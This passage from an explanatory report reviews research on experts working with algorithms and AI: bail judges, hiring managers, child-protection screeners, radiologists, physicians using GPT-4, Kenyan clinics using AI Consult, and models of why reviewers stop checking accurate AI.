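The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This probably wasn't luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance. The estimates for individual judges were still too noisy to identify the best ones reliably, so the economists compared the habits of two groups, the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm and everyone else. Defendants' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher under the first group than under the algorithm, and 1.5 points lower under the second.

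The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and did so for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, political party, race, gender and having a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. The economists built models that predicted each group's decisions from only the facts available to the algorithm. If the judges had followed these models, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges actually did better than their model, which suggests that their additional information helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have decided better by ignoring whatever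 else they were considering.

Some of the difference between the weaker and stronger judges was in how they used the reports on each defendant. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is very informative about risk. They were also more likely than the stronger judges to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker group put more weight on a defendant's race, while the stronger group put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

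The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while already on pretrial release. Over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Among all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The extra detentions did almost nothing to reduce misconduct among those released. The overreaction adds noise, because a defendant's freedom depends on which case came up a day or two earlier, and bias, because the extra detentions fall mainly on non-white people.

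Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also more likely to be fairer than it. The economists measured fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend, and about a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm did.

However, the stronger judges may have reduced defendants' risk as well as predicted it. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges' success came from these measures. That would still be a good reason to let them decide, but it wouldn't show that they predicted who was dangerous better than the algorithm did.

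### A randomised trial with a different result

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reflects better on human judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without depositing money. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their criminal history and age, and a fixed formula that turns the scores into a recommendation. For each case, the researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output.

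Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the judge handles 1,000 cases with the tool and 1,000 without it. Nobody knows how many people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, but the number should be about the same in both. If the judge gives signature bonds to 550 such people without the tool and 560 with it, the tool must have prevented about 10 unnecessary cash bail orders. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people in either group would stay out of trouble.

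In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but the judge's accuracy did not change significantly.

The tool did not decide alone in any group of cases in the trial, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. They could see what the defendant did next when the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not when the judge was harsher than the tool. Because the tool was usually harsher, they had outcomes for many of the disagreements and could narrow the range of possible results.

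The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they would have released who were then arrested again. The judge was clearly better overall if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. If the two mistakes are equally bad, or the new arrest is worse, the comparison is inconclusive. The tool was never clearly better, even when the researchers treated one kind of mistake as 100 times as bad as the other.

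They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge. We can infer little from this about newer AI systems or about what a model could do with the full case file.

The two bail studies differ partly because they measure different things. The mid-Atlantic study compares judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so it tests which of them ranks defendants better. The Dane County trial tests the tool's actual recommendations, including how many people should get cash bail. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would offend. A tool ranks them perfectly but recommends cash bail for the 40 riskiest, 15 of them unnecessarily. A judge who ranks them much less accurately imposes cash bail on only 20, 10 of them unnecessarily. The tool recommends more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposes, although it would recommend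 none if it were limited to 20 people.

The tool's harshness probably isn't the whole explanation. A harsh tool that ranked people well should also have let noticeably fewer future offenders go, but the trial found no significant difference in that number. The Wisconsin tool may have been weaker than the mid-Atlantic one, which the city built and tested on its own defendants. The result may also partly reflect the skill of one unusually good judge, because Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge working with and without the tool. A court with 62 judges would have a few who could match that skill. The Wisconsin figures are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

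### How recommendations shift the blame

How many people should get a harsh recommendation is a policy choice, and changing it can change what judges do even if they learn nothing new about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied such a case in Kentucky. Court staff phoned judges with information about each new arrest, which could include whether an algorithm rated the person as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law began recommending that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, while the algorithm stayed the same.

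About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of them without money bail. After the law took effect, that share rose by about 15 percentage points. It didn't rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, where previously they could choose whether to, so some of the change might have come from judges seeing the algorithm's prediction for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

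An even simpler check was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk, yet the share they released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. She told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Judge Hall's habit of citing a risk score when a victim opposed his decision fits this account. But judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

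Selective labels make this problem with blame worse because, as McKay points out, only lenient mistakes are visible. No one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which makes harsh decisions hard to study and hard to criticize. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to override recommendations to release and follow recommendations to detain, whatever she thinks of the algorithm's accuracy.

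Elections seem to strengthen that incentive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A court that tracked only override rates would have seen its judges agree more with the algorithm and might have concluded that their decisions had improved.

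Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, perhaps partly because of how they read the risk labels. According to a 2019 study described in Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, they treated "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and close to high risk for Black ones. So even a tool that gave identical recommendations for similar people could leave a racial gap in who was released. The article also reports that pretrial releases rose by 13% in 2011, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by 2016, after judges got more freedom to ignore the recommendations.

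### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers can't see how well rejected applicants would have done, but they can compare managers who often overrule a test with managers who rarely do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) made this comparison at companies that used a job test to recruit for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and a manager could hire a yellow applicant while green ones were still available.

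Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left their jobs sooner, which was costly for companies that had to keep recruiting and training replacements. If these managers had overruled the test because they noticed something important in an interview, their hires should have been better.

Comparing managers in this way is less reliable than randomising who gets discretion. A manager in a town with few good applicants might have to overrule the test more often and also lose staff faster. Staying longer is only one part of being a good employee, although it matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover. Still, the result suggests that many of these managers mistook a good impression in an interview for useful private information.

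### Child protection in Allegheny County

The evidence most favourable to overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. To help them, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

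*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show workers the wrong scores. The researchers worked out the correct scores and checked how workers had responded. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

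This is direct evidence that people can override an algorithm selectively, which they must do for their overrides to help. If the workers had just been sceptical of the tool in general, they would have rejected correct scores as often as wrong ones. But the study tested their response to a fault in the data, and a wrong score may have looked odd beside what the caller said or what was in the family's records. Workers might be much worse at noticing an error that a properly working model makes on an unusual family. The study also doesn't show that children were safer as a result.

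In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. Researchers found the opposite among Kentucky judges, so human discretion has no fixed effect on racial disparities.

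The study's results on accuracy were less clear-cut, and a smaller gap doesn't always mean more accurate decisions. Accuracy is hard to define here because the tool predicts removal from home, which is a decision made by caseworkers and courts. As with tools that predict rearrest, a worker who corrects for bias in the recorded outcome can look less accurate.

In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), workers described relying on details of the allegation that the tool didn't use. They also said they had to judge whether a child was safe now, while the score concerned the next two years. They sometimes followed a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as pressure from the organisation to use the tool, so some agreement was probably reluctant even in an agency whose workers recognised many wrong scores.

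None of these studies randomised who saw a score. In a separate trial, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomised whether teams of child protection workers had a risk tool when deciding which reports to investigate. Children had fewer injuries that needed hospital treatment when the team had the tool. Surprisingly, this wasn't because the teams followed the scores more closely. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool summarised the family's history, so the team could concentrate on the allegation.

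If that explanation is right, an override rate is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness. A team might discuss a high score, decide that old records explain it, and spend the rest of the meeting on what the caller saw that morning. The log would record only that the team rejected the score. The trial also measured harm to children directly, unlike the one in Dane County, which first had to define which decisions were correct.

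### Why overrides help in some places and hurt in others

Child protection workers probably have more useful private information than the mid-Atlantic judges did. Those judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, so the judges' private information was mostly a few extra lines on the same report, such as an address or a description of the charge. An Allegheny call worker hears about something that may have happened an hour ago, which a score based on county records can't reflect.

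Even within one profession, some people know much more than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* cites research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply. It also cites research in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how much patients stood to benefit.

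Whether overrides help also depends on the quality of the algorithm. The fault in Allegheny created errors that workers had a good chance of noticing. The share of mid-Atlantic judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95% when the economists compared them with a more sophisticated machine learning model.

A tool's quality can also vary from one office to the next. A pretrial manager told Riley that her state had let each jurisdiction fill in the software's fields however it thought best. Counties using the Public Safety Assessment also differed on which crimes counted as violent. Two judges using the same tool could therefore have quite different reasons to trust it, perhaps without knowing it.

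Few of these professionals get good feedback. A judge in the mid-Atlantic city often doesn't find out even when someone she released is arrested again, because the new case generally goes to a different judge. She learns mostly from other judges' worst cases, which may be why a single shocking arrest affected the weaker judges so much. A call worker might at least hear about the same family again.

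Working in a team may also help. Averaging four independent judgments of the same case would halve the noise (the typical distance from the average). The benefit would be smaller in a meeting, where colleagues influence one another, but someone who has to explain an override to them may drop a weak reason for it. Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval could have a similar effect, but it could also stop a worker from making a correct override. Melissa Beebe drew blood from a patient for a similar reason, believing she needed a physician's permission to refuse.

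Incentives also differ, though not always in ways that favour child protection. A bail judge usually decides alone and risks public blame mainly for being lenient. A call worker may also fear dismissing a report about a child who is later hurt, which would push her towards investigating more families.

Courts and child protection agencies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A court could test the effect of feedback by randomly choosing half its judges to receive regular reports on what happened to the people they released. If those judges' overrides became more accurate than their colleagues', poor feedback would be part of the explanation. If not, the court would have more reason to suspect that the judges lacked useful information beyond what the algorithm had, or had too much to lose from being lenient.

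## Experiments in which the AI is more accurate than the expert

Most of the bail judges did worse than a simple points score, but economists had to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. Experimenters can avoid that problem by using cases with agreed answers. They can then compare the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. When the AI is more accurate than people, they usually do better with its help than without it, but still worse than the AI alone.

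### Average results across experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result compared people, an AI and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores, and a difference measured this way is called Hedges' g. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of about 10 points and a loss of about 3.

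Whether combining people with AI helped depended mainly on which was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
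| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people's departures from the AI's answers lowered the number of correct answers by 4 in every 100. In the bird task, they raised it by 17, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

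The participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. Results did not differ significantly by type of participant, or by whether people saw the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output. Most tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, people working with the AI did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

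In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update that covers only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. That loss looks bigger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' misreadings. They also excluded preprints, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

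Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. An employer can learn from the other results that AI helps its staff, but not whether staff using the AI do better than the AI alone.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Radiologists are a good test because they often have information about a patient that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

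Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one person's estimates with and without the AI. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's estimates. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

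The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it gave a middling probability. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would not get worse, because she would give an uninformative estimate no weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes, which they measured with this equation:

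log-odds of the final estimate = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate)

The model measures the AI's evidence as the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, the weight on this evidence, b, was 0.26, and the weight on their own assessment, d, was 0.88. Both should be 1, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI, which the researchers call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not, and the AI's output is 8 times more likely when the condition is present. She should raise her estimate from 50% to 89%, but with a b of 0.26 she raises it only to 63%.

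Automation neglect, or giving the AI's estimate too little weight, can't alone explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The other mistake is signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own even though both are based on the same image.

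Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist put the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%, which is well above 10%, so she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. If it usually gives about 50% for images that look this suspicious to her, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In about 22% of the readings, a radiologist who overlooked this shared evidence would have adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI increased the average error.

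The radiologists' unaided estimates still contained useful information that the AI's lacked. A formula that combined the two would have reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. When the radiologists combined them themselves, they scored lower than the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated who should read which X-rays. When the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its estimate. When its estimate was uncertain, radiologists did better, usually without seeing it. For one common finding, radiologists would read only about half of the cases, even if missing it were extremely serious. *AutoAnalysis* similarly found, in an exploratory analysis, that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task.

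The experiment is weaker evidence about radiologists who have used a system for years, because its participants saw 50 example cases beforehand, which may not be enough to learn where the AI goes wrong. About 48% of them did better with the AI, and experience didn't predict which ones. Their answers were also scored against specialists' opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, so a radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would have been marked wrong.

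### Physicians with GPT-4

Language models can use a patient's written history as well as test results, which removes some of the advantage the radiologists had. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

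The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its adjusted score was 16 percentage points higher than that of physicians without GPT-4, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

The comparison favoured GPT-4 in some ways. The researchers had refined its prompt in advance, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before. Answers earned points for written evidence on several diagnoses, which physicians might have cut short because they had only about ten minutes per case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations for the gap, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

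As in other tests on written files, the physicians had no information that GPT-4 lacked. Other clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and summarised what they found, so GPT-4 did not have to do that work. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis by AI without a physician's oversight.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage the patients in five written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. This result may be consistent with the diagnostic trial, which was too small to rule out a gain of up to 8 points. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models. These would score higher by themselves, but would help physicians only to the extent that physicians followed their advice.

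### AI Consult at Penda Health

A trial in working clinics can show whether patients get better, which written cases can't. At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and often works without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but doesn't have to follow it.

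One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest through her stethoscope. The infant turned out to have a heart defect. Njeri credited the AI tool with helping her catch it and said that on any other day she would have sent the child home. The AI couldn't hear the child's heart, so the diagnosis also depended on her examination.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly given half of its clinical officers access to AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the officers who had it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

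Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure, funded by the Gates Foundation and reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The decision support system again used GPT-4o. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

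| Measure | Study | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors in the notes | Korom and colleagues | about 29% | about 35% |
| Treatment errors in the notes | Korom and colleagues | about 49% | about 57% |
| Not feeling better after 8 days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The error rates in the table follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report. Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. The reviewing physicians found treatment errors in about half the visits, yet more than 95% of patients who answered a follow-up call felt better. Many primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, so even a large drop in errors may prevent few bad outcomes.

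In the later trial, before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often when officers had AI than when they did not, but the two groups worked in different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Only 196 patients had a treatment failure, too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

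Some of the improvement in the earlier study may have been in the notes rather than the care. The reviewers saw only what officers had written, so an officer who recorded more would look better even if she treated the patient the same way. In the later trial, experts again rated the AI group's notes higher, but found no significant difference in antibiotic or malaria prescriptions or in the treatment of high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

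The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is more positive than the main result supports. The article also quotes a warning that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. GPT-4o wasn't the strongest model even then, but Penda valued its speed because officers needed advice before the patient moved on.

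### Ignoring correct advice and accepting wrong advice

Two experts can have the same average score with an AI but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each expert alone is right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI in 85. For each expert, both she and the AI are right in 65 cases, only she is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 5. A stubborn expert keeps 9 of the 10 answers that only she got right, but accepts only 4 of the 20 that only the AI got right. A more trusting expert accepts 13 of those 20 but gives up all 10 of her own. Both end up with 78 correct answers, but the stubborn expert gets 16 cases wrong by rejecting correct advice and 1 by accepting wrong advice, while the trusting expert gets 7 wrong by rejecting correct advice and 10 by accepting wrong advice.

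Penda's officers behaved more like experts who stubbornly override the AI, at least with red alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers who could see the alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as officers whose tool ran in the background without showing them. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found that most were good, and began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% among those who couldn't.

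An officer could sometimes clear an alert by changing the notes without changing the treatment, so this measure can be gamed. But the results of the physicians' reviews also improved. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% after the coaching began.

Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts from the later trial. The panel judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their responses unjustified. At most 82 of those were responses to neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 were unjustified responses to good advice. By contrast, officers accepted unsafe or inappropriate advice at most 42 times.

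Of the 1,000 pieces of advice, 918 were good. If all mistakes were equally serious, officers would have had to be about 11 times as likely to reject one of the other 82 as to reject a good one for their rejections to do more good than harm. Some officers may have had good reasons that the panel didn't know about, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 634 rejections.

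The radiologists gave the AI too little weight when it was confidently right that a condition was absent, but they gave its uncertain estimates too much weight and moved away from their own better judgments. Research on automation bias deals mainly with people who accept wrong advice.

Red alerts also leave out the problems AI Consult missed. In the 2025 study, reviewing physicians found diagnostic errors in about 21% of the visits where the tool's last diagnosis check was green, and treatment errors in about 34% of those where its last treatment check was green. Some of these errors are debatable, because two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. But when a green signal was wrong, the officer had no advice to reject and could catch the mistake only by checking a decision the tool had just approved.

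## Whether experts stop checking as AI improves

AI Consult was wrong in about a fifth of the visits it marked green, so a clinical officer at Penda who rechecked those visits would have found mistakes often enough to make checking worthwhile. If a better model cut the error rate to one in a hundred, she would have to recheck about 100 visits for each mistake she found. Economic models predict that people in her position will stop checking unless someone gives them a reason to continue. Experiments with professionals only partly support this prediction. Some professionals check less when the AI is good, but many still reject correct advice.

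### What it costs to keep a reviewer checking

Suppose that checking an output costs a reviewer c in time and effort, that a share e of outputs are wrong, and that she finds every error she checks for. Her employer rewards her only for the errors she finds. Each check earns her the reward with probability e, so she gains by checking only if

reward ≥ c/e.

The reward must be at least 10c when one output in ten is wrong, and at least 100c when one in a hundred is wrong. The employer's total bill stays the same, because it pays the larger reward a tenth as often. But the same money buys one correction instead of ten, and the reviewer checks about 100 outputs for each payment.

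The employer's bill rises if it can see only whether the final answer was right. It then has to pay for right answers, and a reviewer who approves everything from a 99% accurate AI collects 99% of the money without checking. If checking a case costs her c and the AI's error rate is e, the reward must still be at least c/e to make checking worthwhile. But the employer now pays it on every case, so with a 1% error rate it pays at least 100c for work that costs her c. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their research and lists three ways a firm might respond. It could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

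Suppose a check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time and the AI is wrong once in 100 cases. Finding an error then takes $500 worth of time, so checking is worthwhile if the average error does more than $500 of damage. But a check corrects the answer only once in 100 cases, so an employer that pays reviewers for right answers has to pay $500 on every case to make checking worth their time. That comes to $50,000 per error, so the employer will let through errors that do $10,000 of damage, even though they are well worth catching. When the AI is wrong once in ten cases, finding an error takes $50 worth of time and the employer has to pay $500 per error, so far fewer worthwhile checks go undone.

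Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of final answers, the minimum payment needed to keep reviewers checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. If the employer pays a fixed amount per right answer, that minimum rises tenfold as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. With more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, the minimum they derive only doubles over that range for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk. They propose planting known errors and paying reviewers for catching them.

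The proofs assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that the employer can't take money away from them. Many professionals have more at stake. A doctor who approves a fatal error may face a lawsuit or lose her licence, and most doctors care what happens to their patients. A heavy enough penalty could keep someone checking without huge payments, but it could also push her towards whichever decision attracts less blame, as fear of publicity did with some bail judges. Wharton's summary also claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but the proofs can't establish it because they leave professional norms out.

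*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a reason for an employer to want a less accurate AI. In its model, the employer gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices may suit the employer better, but the employer may also need the person to find out what each option is worth, and someone who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort. An employer that wants the effort is more likely to let the person decide and invests less in making the AI reliable. It may even adopt a biased AI.

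Individual reviewers face a similar choice on each case. *When Thinking Pays Off*, a 2025 paper, models a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She accepts it unless her own answer is more likely to be right by a margin that depends on the effort divided by what she stands to gain or lose. If her stakes are worth 20 times the effort, that margin is five percentage points, so she will accept an answer that is 90% likely to be right even if she could reach 94% by doing the work. This is sensible for her, but the patient might prefer that she do the work.

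Checking may also stop abruptly. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) includes a model in which part of a worker's effort makes a difference only when the AI fails. If the burden of effort is a tenth of the value it produces, she makes a full effort until the AI is reliable 90% of the time, then suddenly cuts back. Her manager could see no change in her work as the AI improves from 70% to 89%, and wrongly conclude that a few more points wouldn't change it either.

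### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known test of these predictions, a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer.

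He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 résumés were practice, with feedback after each decision. The main results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

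| AI the recruiters had | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations they followed | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate because they had stopped paying attention. The evidence that they were less accurate is weak. They made the correct decision one percentage point less often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale, the group with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

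The difference in time is much clearer, but it comes from recruiters with the 75% AI, who took ten seconds longer per résumé. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. So the experiment suggests that a visibly flawed AI makes people work harder, but it offers little sign that a good one makes them work less than they would alone. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

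The recruiters also rejected far too many of the AI's recommendations. Those with the 85% AI departed from about 26% of its recommendations, although only 15% were wrong. Those with the perfect AI rejected about 15%, despite being told it was right more than 99% of the time. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins makes the same criticism, pointing out that the 85% AI would have done much better without recruiters, and that recruiters did not improve on the 75% AI alone.

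Dell'Acqua's theory doesn't quite fit his recruiters' task. For simplicity, it assumes that a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer, so an AI good enough to discourage effort can easily make the final decision worse. His recruiters were right only 72% of the time by themselves, so extra effort could improve their decisions much less than the theory assumes. The theory fits better where the reviewer could catch most of the AI's errors if she tried.

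Experienced recruiters were more independent, which helped them with the weaker AI but limited their gains from the perfect one. They gained about 3 percentage points from the 75% accurate AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 11 points and less experienced recruiters gained 17.

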